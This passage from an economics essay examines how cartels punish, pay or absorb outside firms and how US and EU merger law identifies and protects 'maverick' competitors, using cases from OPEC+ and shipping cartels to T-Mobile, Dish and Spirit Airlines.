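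By late 2026 the group was losing members as well as competing with outsiders. The United Arab Emirates left both OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May, after 59 years in OPEC. MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026) reports that the country pumped 3.9 million barrels a day in September, 470,000 more than the quota it would have had in May. The International Energy Agency expected 4.4 million for September. The UAE's exit could reduce OPEC's share of world crude output from 35 to 31 percent, according to US government data in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026). With the elasticities used above, that fall would lower the best markup from 42 to 37 percent.

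The departure's effect on oil prices is hard to judge because the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February, disrupted supplies and pushed prices up. Most of the Gulf producers still in OPEC+ were pumping less than their quotas allowed. An outsider's extra output does little to undermine a quota system while a war is restricting output more than the quotas are.

The 21 remaining members have left their output targets alone. Enerdata's *OPEC+ maintains crude oil production targets for December 2026* (2026) reports that seven of them (Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq, Kuwait, Kazakhstan, Algeria and Oman) kept theirs unchanged for December. The whole group met on 29 November to settle its policy for 2027, and it planned to base new quotas on its first review of how much each member could produce. It postponed the decision, citing market "uncertainty", according to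 Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026). *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that delegates attributed the delay to Iraq's challenge to the review. They said the current targets would stay in place for the first quarter of 2027. The next full meeting is due in June.

The review put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq considers this too low, and Kazakhstan has made the same complaint about its own figure. Iraq was seeking a quota of 5.9 million barrels, according to Reuters' *Iraq considers suspending Opec membership* (2026). *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Iraq's oil ministry then denied that the country was considering suspending its membership or leaving. Whatever Iraq intends, the UAE's exit has made a threat to leave more believable.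 The other members could raise Iraq's quota to keep it in, but they would then have to pump less themselves or accept a lower price, and Kazakhstan would have a stronger case for an increase.

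## How coordinating firms punish, pay or absorb outsiders

A bigger quota for Iraq would reward its continued cooperation, and some groups also pay for the cooperation of firms that never joined. They may also undercut an outsider, cut it off from supplies or customers, press it to join, or buy it. *Dominant-Firm Conduct by Cartels* (Grinberg, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) looked for such measures in European Commission decisions on 47 industrial cartels from 2000 to 2010. It found measures against outsiders in 15 of the 43 cartels that did not cover their whole market. The true share may be higher, because the Commission can prove a cartel without recording what its members did to outsiders. But the 15 include some mild cases, such as copper tube makers that licensed patents to one another without royalties.

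### Price cuts aimed at one rival

A general price war costs a large group more than it costs a small outsider. If the two large firms in the earlier example still make 80 of the 100 sales and cut their price from $10 to $6, they give up $320 a week to take a much smaller profit away from the workshops. A group therefore tries to limit its cuts to the outsider's customers. When the shipping line DADG began serving one South African port in 1894, the British-led cartel on the route lowered its rates to that port on fertilizer and machinery.

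In *Entry and Predation*, Scott Morton (1996) studied this cartel and two others, which ran scheduled services from Britain to India and the Far East. All three openly fixed rates and sailings, as the law then allowed. She found that new lines entered these routes 47 times between 1879 and 1929. The cartels fought 14 of the newcomers, typically by halving rates for about three months. They drove out six and admitted the other eight. They also admitted most of the newcomers they did not fight.

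In Scott Morton's model, a cartel fights if the profit it would recover, multiplied by its chance of winning, exceeds the expected cost of the war. For example, if making room for a newcomer would cost the members £100,000 in later profits and a war would cost £40,000, they would need a better than 40 percent chance of driving it out. Cartels should therefore target weak newcomers, and they did fight young lines more often. They fought eight lines that were less than five years old and six older ones, although older lines entered more than twice as often. After allowing for differences in size and trade conditions, Scott Morton estimates that a young line was about 36 percentage points more likely to face a war. Wars were less likely when trade on the route was growing, since members then had more profit to lose and could make room for a newcomer without giving up sailings of their own.

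Scott Morton attributes the pattern to young lines' smaller cash reserves, which left them unable to survive low rates for long. Ordinary competition explains the pattern less well, because a newcomer's age should not affect how far its extra ships push rates down. Some rates also recovered without any reduction in supply. The rate to Bombay fell from 20 rupees to 5 when Austrian Lloyd entered in 1881, then returned to 20 even though Austrian Lloyd stayed.

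Fourteen wars are a small sample, however, and young lines may have lacked other things besides cash. Podolny and Scott Morton (1999), in *Social Status, Entry and Predation*, found that these cartels were 40 percent less likely to prey on newcomers whose owners had high social status. Such owners may have had richer relatives to borrow from, but cartel members may also have trusted them more to keep an agreement.

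A targeted war costs some members much more than others, and the shipping lines often paid one another to even out the burden. It can also make cheating harder to detect, because once members are allowed to undercut outsiders, a low price no longer proves that a member is cheating. The citric acid cartel kept what it called a "Serbia list" of Chinese producers whose customers it would target with lower prices. Its members agreed that they could win back lost accounts "at whatever price was necessary". By early 1993 they were complaining that one member, Jungbunzlauer, did not always keep to the agreement.

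### Cutting off supplies and customers

The members of a cartel of carbon and graphite producers all refused to sell graphite to EKL, an East German firm that cut it into finished products, and all undercut EKL with every customer. A refusal to supply costs each member its profit on those sales, and it fails if a single member, or another outsider, keeps selling. Roche and BASF planned to keep selling vitamins to independent firms that made blends, but at a higher price, which they expected would squeeze the smaller blenders out over time.

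The shipping cartels used a deferred rebate to keep customers from switching. They usually returned 10 percent of a merchant's freight payments over six months, but only if the merchant used no other line during those months or for a further six to nine. A merchant who spent £100 a month on freight could therefore lose about £120 by giving a newcomer one month's cargo. The newcomer could not make up that loss even by carrying the cargo free, which would save the merchant only £100. A newcomer with enough ships to take all the merchant's business could compensate the merchant more easily, because it could spread the cost over many sailings. Scott Morton observes only the lines that did enter, so we cannot tell from the 47 cases how many the rebate kept away.

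### Paying outsiders to hold back

At a price of $10, the workshops in the earlier example sell 20 units a week. If their unit costs are spread evenly between $7 and $10, they earn about $30 a week, and their sales cost the two large firms $80 a week. Both sides would gain if the large firms paid the workshops $50 a week to close. But if four large firms shared the market, each would gain only $20 from the closure, so none would pay the $50 alone.

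Cartels have dealt with this problem by sharing the cost among their members. According to Grinberg and colleagues, an international nitrogen cartel collected money from its members in proportion to their sales and used it to compensate Belgian producers for restricting output. In the vitamin B2 cartel, Roche and BASF discovered that Coors, an American outsider, had more capacity than they had thought. Roche agreed to buy 155 tonnes from Coors in 1993, half of Coors's capacity, and BASF agreed to buy 43 tonnes from Roche. The Commission's decision describes this split as in line with their quotas of 62 and 38 percent, although 43 tonnes is only 28 percent of 155.

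Payments stop working when they attract more outsiders. A workshop with unit costs of $10.50 could not profitably sell at $10, but it might still ask for money to stay closed if the large firms do not know its costs.

The German cement cartel, which lasted from at least 1991 until 2002, shared its profits with wholesalers rather than with rival producers. Its main outside threat was cheap Eastern European cement, which wholesalers could import. *Rent sharing to control noncartel supply in the German cement market* (2018), by Harrington, Hüschelrath and Laitenberger, investigates testimony that the cartel bought the wholesalers' loyalty. A member would let a wholesaler invoice the customer and charge a fee, even though the cement went straight from the member's plant to the customer.

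If this was the purpose, members should have sold through wholesalers more often where imports were a greater threat. The study's model predicts more of these sales where the nearest Eastern European plant was closer and where the cartel controlled less Eastern European capacity. A statistical analysis of when members used a wholesaler supports both predictions. An ordinary need for distributors would not obviously produce this pattern.

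A companion paper, *The discontent cartel member and cartel collapse* (Harrington, Hüschelrath and colleagues, 2015), uses invoices from 36 customers. Cement plants invoiced customers directly in 19 percent of the observations during the cartel and 51 percent afterwards. The mix of regions in the data also changed, so the end of the payments may not explain the whole increase. Customers who bought directly paid about €3.60 a tonne less, which suggests that buyers bore at least part of the wholesalers' fee, though the estimate is imprecise.

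### Pressing outsiders to join

Threats can bring an outsider into a cartel as well as drive it out of the market. Members of the chloroprene rubber cartel threatened the producer Denka with anti-dumping proceedings, which can lead to duties on imports sold at unfairly low prices. In carbon and graphite products, a small firm, Hoffmann, joined under pressure from the larger ones (Grinberg, Marshall and colleagues, *Monopolization Conduct by Cartels*, 2025). The shipping cartels combined threats with offers. In July 1903 the lines in the Bombay trade agreed to quote very low rates until the Strick Line's next boat to the Persian Gulf was out of the way. By the end of August they were discussing a proposal to give Strick a monthly sailing to Bombay if it left the Gulf trade.

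When a cartel recruits an outsider, its existing members give up sales to the newcomer. The newcomer keeps its capacity and ambitions, however, and may cheat later if its quota is too small. The cement cartel collapsed because of Readymix, a growing member that the group had held to a fixed share, although Readymix had never been an outsider to the eastern part of the cartel.

The cartel based its quotas largely on past market shares or, in the former East Germany, on the past capacity of the plants that members had bought there. Readymix then expanded its plant at Rüdersdorf, near Berlin, until it made up 40 percent of the company's German capacity. To use that capacity, Readymix sold more than its quota and misreported its output to the trade association that collected the figures. Another member, Dyckerhoff, calculated that Readymix had concealed about 4 million of the 10.4 million tonnes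 it made at Rüdersdorf between 1993 and 1997, while Readymix put the figure at 2.9 million. After the others found out, Readymix compensated them, partly by giving up some of its quota, and resumed cooperating.

Harrington and colleagues use a model to show why such a firm might cooperate for years and then stop. In one of their examples, four firms each have a quarter of sales and a discount factor of 0.7, and one of them has enough capacity to supply 90 percent of the market. If the whole market's profit per period is 1, that firm can earn 0.9 by cheating once, after which nobody earns anything. Keeping to its quota is worth 0.25/0.3, or 0.83, so it would rather cheat. But if demand grows by a quarter, the quota is worth 1.04. So if the chance of growth is at least one in five, the firm waits to see whether demand will grow.

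Demand in eastern Germany fell instead, with about 65,000 new buildings put up there in 1997 and 34,000 in 2002. In November 2001 Readymix announced that it would supply its own concrete plants in southern Germany, which had been buying cement from other cartel members. It began in February 2002 and also cut its list prices drastically. Its average list price that year was €44.82 a tonne, while the other members' customers had paid an average of €62.69 after discounts in 2001. The other members responded mainly with bigger discounts. By 2003 their prices after discounts had fallen further than Readymix's, and Readymix had begun to raise its prices again.

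Harrington and colleagues treat a maverick as a firm outside the cartel, and Readymix as a discontented member that was willing to collude on better terms. If a maverick is defined by its incentives instead, Readymix became one when its unused capacity made it the member most likely to end the arrangement. A larger quota might have kept it in the cartel, but the other members would have had to cut their own sales while demand was falling.

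### Buying the outsider

Buying an outsider gives the buyer control of its capacity, so the group does not have to persuade it to cooperate. In 1997 SGL, a member of the carbon and graphite cartel, took over EKL, a firm the cartel had tried to cut off from graphite supplies. Members of a separate cartel in specialty graphite acquired companies "to kill the competition". The buyer bears the cost unless the others contribute, although every member benefits from the higher price. Owners who know that the members benefit can ask for more than their firm would be worth in a competitive market. Buying outsiders fails if new firms can enter easily, since high prices and generous takeover offers both encourage entry.

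A takeover is harder to hide than a payment, and merger law may prevent it. HeidelbergCement, the largest German producer, revealed plans to buy Readymix in late 2003, after the cartel had collapsed, but the German Federal Cartel Office blocked the purchase. Cemex, a Mexican company with no previous business in Germany, bought Readymix in 2005.

### Which cartels turn on outsiders

In *Cartels as Two-Stage Mechanisms* (2009), Heeb, Kovacic, Marshall and Marx suggest that a cartel first brings its own members under control and then moves against other firms. Joint measures need organization because members must agree on a target, share the cost and trust one another not to profit from the fight. Grinberg and colleagues (2025) accept this but argue that a cartel has the strongest incentive to move against outsiders when they are the reason its control is incomplete. When its sales fall, such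 a cartel cannot tell whether a member cheated or an outsider took the customers, so it sometimes starts a price war by mistake.

The two large firms in the earlier example earn $320 a week between them when the workshops are open and $400 when they are closed. If the large firms can always tell who took their customers, removing the workshops is worth $80 a week. If the workshops' sales instead confuse them into price wars that leave no profit one week in four, they average $240 a week, and removing the workshops is worth $160. If price wars would be just as frequent without the workshops, removing them raises the average only from $240 to $300, a gain of $60.

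In the Commission's cases, Grinberg and colleagues found that nine of the 18 cartels with little evidence of internal trouble took measures against outsiders, compared with six of the 25 with notable trouble. This agrees with Heeb and colleagues' suggestion, but with so few cartels, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine. The classification is also uncertain. Grinberg and colleagues count the vitamins cartel as a single case with little trouble, even though its vitamin C members quarrelled and stopped cooperating. Moving it to the other group would narrow the gap from 26 percentage points to 20. The decisions lack the detail to identify cartels whose trouble came from outsiders, so the prediction that such cartels are the most aggressive remains untested.

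### Cheap brands in French mobile telephony

Established firms can also respond with a fighting brand, a cheap brand sold alongside the main one to compete with a low-priced rival. It works like a targeted price cut, because customers who stay with the main brand keep paying more. But some of the main brand's customers switch to the cheap brand, and the firm loses margin on each one.

Until 2012 France had three mobile network operators: Orange, SFR and Bouygues Telecom. Free Mobile entered in January of that year with much cheaper plans. Around the same time, Orange launched a low-cost brand called Sosh, SFR launched Red, and Bouygues launched B&You. Using a model of demand and competition in the French market, Bourreau, Sun and Verboven (2021) conclude in *Market Entry, Fighting Brands, and Tacit Collusion* that the three operators had been tacitly colluding to keep their product ranges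 narrow, so that cheap plans would not draw customers away from expensive ones. Free's entry gave each operator a stronger incentive to abandon this understanding. They argue that the new brands ended it, as well as being a response to Free.

In an invented example, two operators each have 100 customers and earn $20 a month from each one. A customer of a cheap brand would bring in $8 a month.

| Situation | Neither has a cheap brand | Only this operator has one | Both have one | Discount factor needed |
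|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before entry | $2,000 | $2,080 | $1,400 | 0.12 |
| After entry | $1,400 | $1,600 | $1,280 | 0.63 |

(The dollar figures are one operator's monthly profit.)

Before a newcomer enters, an operator that launches a cheap brand alone wins 40 customers from its rival, but 20 of its own customers switch to the cheaper plan. It gains only $80 a month, then loses $600 a month once its rival follows. The newcomer then takes 30 customers from each operator. A cheap brand can now win many of them back, and only ten of the operator's remaining customers switch to it. The gain from launching first rises to $200 a month, while the later loss falls to $120 because the newcomer has already taken much of the profit the operators earned by holding back. Operators with a discount factor of 0.5 would therefore launch cheap brands only after the newcomer enters.

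The French evidence for collusion comes from modelled profits, not from records of an agreement, so it depends on how well the model captures what customers would have done. If the collusion interpretation is right, Free ended the operators' coordination over which products to sell, as well as lowering the price of existing plans. Bourreau, Sun and Verboven estimate that consumers gained considerably from the added variety of Free's plans and the three new brands, and less from the established operators' price cuts in response.

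## How merger law identifies and protects mavericks

Large mergers usually need clearance, so competition authorities often have a chance to stop a takeover of an outsider before it happens. To block one because the target is a maverick, an authority has to show that the firm holds prices down now and would probably continue to without the merger. Official guidelines set out what evidence counts.

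### From Rome Cable to the 2023 guidelines

American merger law protected mavericks before it used the term. In 1959 the aluminium producer Alcoa, which made 27.8 percent of the country's aluminium wire and cable, bought Rome Cable, which made 1.3 percent. The Supreme Court ruled against the purchase in 1964, reasoning that a market with a few large firms tends towards parallel pricing and that "small but significant competitors" may thwart this tendency. The court called Rome an aggressive competitor, citing its new products, research and sales force rather than its prices.

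The 1992 guidelines of the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defined a maverick as a firm with an unusually strong incentive to deviate from coordination. After a 1997 revision, merging companies could also argue that their merger might make coordination harder by lowering a maverick's costs or turning the merged firm into a new maverick.

In 2010 the agencies shifted the emphasis to conduct, describing a maverick as a firm that plays "a disruptive role in the market to the ...". Their examples included a firm that leads price cuts, one that resists increases, and one that threatens an established rival with a new technology or business model. A firm of the last kind can harm a rival that is not coordinating with anyone.

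The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Merger Guidelines* (2023) define a maverick by its disruptive presence alone, but treat it as reducing the risk of coordination only while it "retains the disruptive incentives that drive its behavior". A merger therefore raises concern if it eliminates the maverick or significantly changes those incentives. The loss of a maverick is one of three primary factors, along with high concentration and earlier attempts to coordinate. Any one of these can be enough for the agencies to conclude that a merger materially increases the risk of coordination.

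The draft said the agencies would "presume" this risk. The final text softened this to "may conclude" and dropped a footnote citing the Rome Cable decision from the paragraph on mavericks. According to The Regulatory Review's *Final Merger Guidelines Released* (2024), the agencies cut back their reliance on old case law throughout the document after strong reactions to the draft.

After the change of administration in 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson announced that the 2023 merger guidelines remained in effect. He argued that agencies lose credibility if they rewrite their guidelines after every such change. Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, reports that the agency was using the 2023 guidelines in January 2026 to assess mergers involving artificial intelligence.

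Under the European Commission's 2004 guidelines, a maverick can be identified by its conduct, if it has "a history of preventing or disrupting coordination", or by its incentives, if its characteristics lead it to prefer a different strategy from its rivals'. The Commission normally has few concerns about a merger that adds little to concentration, but it makes an exception if one of the parties is a maverick likely to disrupt coordination.

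The same guidelines contain a broader category, the "important competitive force", which covers a firm with more influence on competition than its market share suggests and does not depend on coordination. In 2023 the EU's highest court made the category easier to apply, holding that such a firm need not stand out from its rivals by pricing especially aggressively.

The European Commission has adopted new merger guidelines to replace its 2004 text, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). They update the guidance on coordination and apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027. McDermott's *A new era for EU merger control?*, a commentary on the draft published in April, found a sharper focus on important competitive forces and coordinated effects. Even a firm with no market share could count as an important competitive force under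 that draft, according to Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU’s Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026).

### TaxACT and the question the court asked

H&R Block agreed in 2010 to buy the company behind TaxACT, a program for preparing tax returns at home. Intuit's TurboTax had about 62 percent of this market, H&R Block 16 percent and TaxACT 13 percent. The Department of Justice sued, calling TaxACT a maverick.

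The department relied mainly on TaxACT's record of giving its product away. TaxACT had offered free federal returns to everyone through a scheme run with the tax authorities. Larger companies matched the offer, and the authorities then restricted who qualified. TaxACT responded by making the same offer on its own website, and its rivals eventually launched free products too. In internal documents, H&R Block discussed the purchase as a way to regain control of pricing.

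Both sides argued at length over whether TaxACT was a maverick or had stopped being one. The judge found the argument unhelpful and asked instead whether TaxACT consistently played a role in the market "that constrains prices". She decided that it did and blocked the merger in 2011. Her question is close to Baker's theory, which focuses on the firm that constrains prices.

InfoSpace, an internet company with no tax software of its own, bought TaxACT a few months later for $287.5 million, the price H&R Block had agreed to pay. The sale kept TaxACT independent of both larger rivals, and the matching price meant that blocking the merger had cost the sellers little. Sellers may lose more when the only eager buyer is a competitor.

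### Corona and the annual price rise

The department's case in beer relied on a pattern similar to Northwest's refusal to follow fare increases. Anheuser-Busch InBev (ABI), which brewed Budweiser and had about 39 percent of US beer sales, announced price increases each year. MillerCoors, with 26 percent, usually followed. Grupo Modelo, the Mexican brewer of Corona, had about 7 percent and often did not. It kept its prices steady to narrow the gap between Corona and cheaper American beers. ABI already owned half of Modelo and agreed in 2012 to buy the rest.

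ABI first offered to sell Modelo's half of Crown, which imported Corona into the United States, to Constellation Brands, which owned the other half. The department objected that Constellation had favoured following ABI's price increases, while Modelo had resisted them. An invented example shows how two partners selling the same beer could disagree. Suppose Modelo earns $5 on each case it brews, the importer earns another $4, and they sell 100 cases. Raising the price by $1 would reduce their sales by 15 cases.

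| | Profit before the rise | Profit after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Importer | $400 | $425 |
| Brewer | $500 | $425 |
| Both together | $900 | $850 |

A company that owned only the importer would want the price rise, while Modelo, which owns the brewery and half the importer, would lose $62.50 from it. Selling only the importer to Constellation would therefore have kept Corona separate from ABI, but Constellation would not have had Modelo's reason to hold the price down. The 2013 settlement required ABI to sell Constellation the importer, a brewery in Mexico and permanent rights to Modelo's brands in the United States. With those assets, Constellation would lose $50 from the price rise in the example.

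Modelo Especial, another of the brands Constellation acquired, overtook Bud Light in 2023 to become the best-selling beer in the United States by value. This growth is consistent with aggressive competition, but it doesn't prove that Constellation restrained ABI's prices. Bud Light was also losing customers to a boycott that year.

Economists have measured coordination in the beer market more closely than in most. *Are we there yet?* (Hatzitaskos and Muhamedrahimov, 2025) reviews studies of beer prices before and after 2008, when Miller and Coors combined their US businesses as MillerCoors. The first study, by Miller and Weinberg in 2017, estimated that MillerCoors then set its prices as if a dollar of profit for its rival Anheuser-Busch InBev were worth 25 to 37 cents to it. Under ordinary competition the figure would have been zero. The study also estimated that coordination raised prices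 by 6 to 8 percent. Coors's prices rose by 10 percent, but the merger's other effects, including lower transport costs, would have raised them by only 3 percent.

Miller, Sheu and Weinberg (2021) built a model that quantifies Baker's theory and can also predict the effects of a merger. A leader announces a premium over the competitive price and raises it until one follower is about to cheat, so that follower's incentive to cheat limits the premium. They estimate that price leadership raised profits 17 percent above the competitive level in 2006 and 2007 and 22 percent above it in 2010 and 2011, and they attribute most of the increase to consolidation. When they simulated mergers in the industry, the limit loosened and the premium rose, even with cost savings large enough to prevent a price rise under ordinary competition.

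In these studies, Modelo's Corona is among the brands that did not coordinate. Modelo therefore limits the coordinating brewers' prices by taking customers when they raise them, but the binding constraint is that of one of the coordinating firms. The department's complaint and the economists' model both imply that ABI should not have been allowed to take over Modelo, but only the complaint's argument depends on Modelo being a maverick.

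Hatzitaskos and Muhamedrahimov argue that finding the binding firm takes more than identifying a maverick. A merger can change that firm's incentives even if the firm is not a party to it, for instance by lowering its rivals' costs, and the direction of the change is hard to predict. The method also requires visible price leadership before the merger, and in industries that have it, the older checklist of conditions that favour coordination already works fairly well.

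### T-Mobile as target and as buyer

AT&T agreed in March 2011 to buy T-Mobile USA, then the fourth-largest US mobile operator, for $39 billion. The Department of Justice sued to block the deal in August. It described T-Mobile as an independent, low-priced rival with a history of innovation, and quoted company documents in which T-Mobile planned to challenge the bigger operators. AT&T replied that T-Mobile was fading because it had been losing contract customers and had no clear path to next-generation network technology.

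AT&T abandoned the merger in December, and T-Mobile became much more disruptive than it had been when the department sued. In 2013 it dropped two-year contracts, and its rivals later did the same. Verizon and AT&T brought back unlimited data plans in 2017 under pressure from T-Mobile and Sprint. T-Mobile had about 33 million customers when the merger collapsed and more than 80 million by the end of 2019.

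AT&T's failed merger with T-Mobile is the best evidence among these cases that an agency can recognize a maverick in advance. But the failed merger also helped strengthen T-Mobile, because AT&T had to pay its parent company $3 billion in cash and give T-Mobile valuable spectrum, the radio frequencies that networks use. Without such a payment, T-Mobile might have been a weaker firm after the merger was blocked.

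T-Mobile's reputation as a maverick worked in its favour when a group of states sued to stop its purchase of Sprint, agreed in 2018. The states' economist, Carl Shapiro, estimated that customers would lose $8.7 billion if the three remaining operators kept prices from falling for a year. Hatzitaskos and Muhamedrahimov point out that nothing in the checklist approach shows that coordination would take that form. They add that courts are generally sceptical of predicted coordination without evidence of it before the merger. The judge approved the deal in February 2020. He described T-Mobile as a maverick that had pushed its larger rivals into changes that helped consumers, and he expected it to continue doing so.

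That expectation relied more on T-Mobile's past behavior than on its incentives. The merger made T-Mobile about as large as AT&T and Verizon, so it had more to lose from a price war and fewer customers left to win. In 2024 it raised prices on some older plans, including ones it had advertised with a promise never to raise the price. By themselves, these increases are weak evidence that its incentives had changed, because inflation could explain them just as well. But the judge had also relied on a plan for a replacement competitor.

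### Making Dish into the fourth operator

The Department of Justice had accepted the merger in 2019 on condition that Dish, a satellite television company, became the new fourth national operator. Under the terms described in *Dish Details Deal to Become Fourth National Carrier* (Brome, 2019), Dish would pay $5 billion for spectrum and for Sprint's prepaid business, including the Boost brand and 9.3 million customers. It could use T-Mobile's network for seven years while building its own, which had to cover 70 percent of the population by June 2023. Missing the deadline would cost Dish up to $2.2 billion.

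Dish reported meeting the coverage target on time, but Boost kept losing customers and had about 7 million by the end of 2024. Although the conditions could make Dish build a network, they could not ensure that people would subscribe to it, and a network with few customers has a very high cost per customer.

In August 2025 Dish's parent company, EchoStar, agreed to sell spectrum to AT&T. *Boost Mobile Gives up on Building Its Own Network* (Brome, 2025) reports that EchoStar also gave up on running its own radio network and moved Boost's customers to AT&T's, with T-Mobile as a secondary supplier. The Dish business that includes Boost filed for bankruptcy in mid-2026, which *Boost Files For Bankruptcy* (Brome, 2026) attributes to a delay in the sale. AT&T has since completed the $23 billion purchase (Telecompaper, *AT&T completes spectrum buy from Echostar for USD 23 billion*). A federal judge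 also released Dish from its promise to build a national network (Law360, *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*). The Department of Justice had requested the release after Dish's spectrum sales to AT&T and SpaceX.

Boost still sells mobile service, but it relies on the networks of two of the three operators it was supposed to discipline. A firm that depends on its rivals in this way may want to undercut them but have little power to do so. If one of the two firms in the $10 example had no plant and bought its units from the other for $9, it could not profitably charge less than $9. The supplier would still earn $3 on every sale it lost to the buyer, and it could stop supplying if the buyer's price fell too far.

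Neenan (2026), in *EchoStar Wireless Losses Worse Than Expected*, reports that EchoStar's latest quarterly wireless losses were worse than expected and that its Dish Wireless unit was in court-supervised mediation with the owners of its towers. SpaceX, which has discussed buying Boost, would bring money and some spectrum of its own, but de Looper (2026), in *SpaceX's Boost Mobile talks still hinge on AT&T and T-Mobile*, reports that analysts doubt it would inherit Boost's network contracts. AT&T and T-Mobile may therefore influence whether a stronger fourth rival appears.

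The European Commission had tried a similar remedy in Austria in 2006, according to Bromfield and Olczak, when it allowed T-Mobile Austria to buy the low-price operator tele.ring on conditions meant to strengthen a small rival, Hutchison 3G. The Commission expected Hutchison to price aggressively because it had similar incentives to tele.ring. Unlike Dish, Hutchison already had a network and customers. A later review by the Commission and the Austrian and Dutch regulators found no sign that the merger had raised Austrian prices. But Hutchison bought another operator, Orange Austria, at the start of 2013, which reduced the market from four networks to three.

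### Spirit after the court saved it

Spirit Airlines sold very cheap seats and charged separately for almost everything else. JetBlue agreed in 2022 to buy it for $3.8 billion, and the Department of Justice sued to block the deal the following March. The department's best evidence was JetBlue's own estimate that average fares fell by 17 percent when Spirit began flying a route and rose by 30 percent when it left. Rivals had also changed their products in response to Spirit. Delta, for example, introduced its stripped-down "basic economy" fares in 2012 on routes where the two airlines competed.

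In January 2024, a federal judge blocked JetBlue's merger with Spirit, mainly to protect travellers who depended on Spirit's low fares. JetBlue planned to remove seats from Spirit's aircraft and fly the planes under its own brand, so Spirit's low-fare product would have disappeared.

Spirit had lost money every year since 2020. It faced higher labour costs, engine faults that grounded some of its aircraft, and bigger airlines that could offer a few cheap seats on each flight while earning their profits from the other seats. In August 2024 it began selling bundled fares with more comfort, moving away from the model the court had just protected. It filed for bankruptcy in November, emerged in March 2025 and filed again that August, then cut many of its routes.

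Spirit's bankruptcies show that its fares were too low for its costs, at least after 2020, and critics of the decision treat them as proof that the court protected a firm with no future. But they don't show that travellers would have been better off with the merger. It would have deliberately ended those fares and left JetBlue, which was itself losing money, with a large debt. A bankrupt airline's aircraft and airport slots can also pass to another low-cost carrier, whereas JetBlue intended to keep Spirit's.

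The court had to decide whether the merger would reduce competition, and JetBlue's own estimates were fairly strong evidence that it would. Whether Spirit could survive alone was a separate question. American law lets merging companies argue that the target is about to fail and has no less harmful buyer, but the test is strict, and JetBlue and Spirit did not rely on it. If a maverick is in serious trouble but does not meet the test, a court can still block its merger, and the maverick may then go out of business.

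### How often authorities use the argument

The maverick argument is less common than these well-known cases suggest. Malcolm Coate, an economist at the FTC, found it in nearly 20 percent of the agency's challenges based on coordinated effects between 1993 and 2003. Bromfield and Olczak, citing the same work, report that the FTC was more likely to challenge a merger if its staff argued that a maverick would stop constraining the market.

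A search of 274 European Commission merger decisions from 2000 to 2013, which left out almost all the mergers cleared quickly, found 22 (8 percent) in which the possibility of a maverick came up. The Commission established that there was a maverick in five of those cases. These mavericks had an average market share of about 9 percent, and the Commission usually pointed to their recent growth as evidence. Growth alone was not always enough. In the merger of the gas suppliers Linde and BOC, the Commission treated Linde as a maverick but did not treat another aggressive rival as one, because it doubted that the rival could expand.

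| Position of the suspected maverick | Cases | Maverick established |
|---|---|---|
| Party to the merger | 13 | 4 |
| Outside the merger | 9 | 1 |

In all four cases where the maverick was one of the merging companies, the companies had to make concessions in the market concerned. In the nine cases where the Commission suspected that a merging company was a maverick but did not establish it, it intervened in that market only twice. Finding that a merging company is a maverick therefore seems to affect the outcome, although the Commission may be more willing to make that finding when the case is strong for other reasons. The Commission prohibited none of the 22 mergers.

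When T-Mobile and Orange merged their British businesses in 2010, the maverick was 3UK, a rival mobile operator that shared part of its network with T-Mobile. Even though 3UK was not part of the merger, the European Commission worried that the merged company would end the sharing arrangement or let its quality decline, and it required remedies. The same dependence on a rival's network later weakened Boost. 3UK remained independent until 2025, when it merged with Vodafone's British business.

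The Commission used the maverick concept purely as the guidelines intend, to show that coordination would become easier, only in the Linde case. In the others it relied wholly or mainly on different arguments, usually that the merged company could raise prices by itself because it would no longer face the maverick. The consultancy Charles River Associates objected that a proper analysis of whether a company could raise prices by itself already includes each firm's costs and prices, so the word "maverick" adds nothing.

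Bromfield and Olczak largely accept this for mavericks outside a merger but defend using the term "maverick" for a firm that is part of one. Standard calculations assume that both firms' products stay on sale after the merger at new prices. A buyer may instead close the maverick's brand or move it upmarket, as JetBlue planned to do with Spirit. Calling the target a maverick draws attention to that possibility. This argument applies well to tele.ring, which the Commission expected to disappear. It is weaker for a merger of Scandinavian petrol retailers in which the Commission said only that the maverick would lose its independence.

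The five also include Oracle's purchase of Sun Microsystems, whose subsidiary MySQL made a free database program. Oracle complained that the Commission had never properly shown MySQL to be a maverick. Oracle still made public commitments about the program's future, and the Commission cleared the deal in January 2010. MySQL was open source, so anyone could copy and modify its code. Its original developer had already used a copy to start a rival version, MariaDB, which Oracle could not eliminate by buying Sun.

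### Is the label an afterthought?

The harshest criticism is that authorities decide to oppose a merger first and find a maverick afterwards. Truth on the Market's *Merger Lore*, which introduces an essay on the "myth of the maverick", says there is "always a reason" to block a merger. In its account, authorities cite monopoly when the firm is too big, coordination when the firms are mid-sized, and a maverick when one of them is small. Fruits makes a similar objection to economic models of mavericks.

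The mobile cases give this criticism some support. T-Mobile's reputation helped one merger fail and another succeed, and the 2010 definition is loose enough to cover almost any firm whose conduct its competitors have disliked. A firm's growth is also a poor test, because a firm can gain customers by offering a better product at a higher price, which puts no pressure on coordination.

Defenders of the maverick label can reply that regulators do not apply it automatically and that it can be checked. In 17 of the 22 European cases, the Commission raised the possibility that a firm was a maverick but did not establish it. Much of the evidence in the American cases also predates the lawsuits. TaxACT had given its product away years before H&R Block made its offer, Modelo had declined to follow ABI's price increases, and JetBlue made its fare estimates for its own use. Simulations like Turner's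 of the 2013 airline merger can also test whether a firm's unusual incentives matter.

The European count is weaker evidence than it looks, because an authority that mentions a maverick may drop the point only because it has found an easier argument. The documents are better evidence because they show that rivals already believed these firms restrained their prices, at a time when the rivals had no reason to help a prosecutor.

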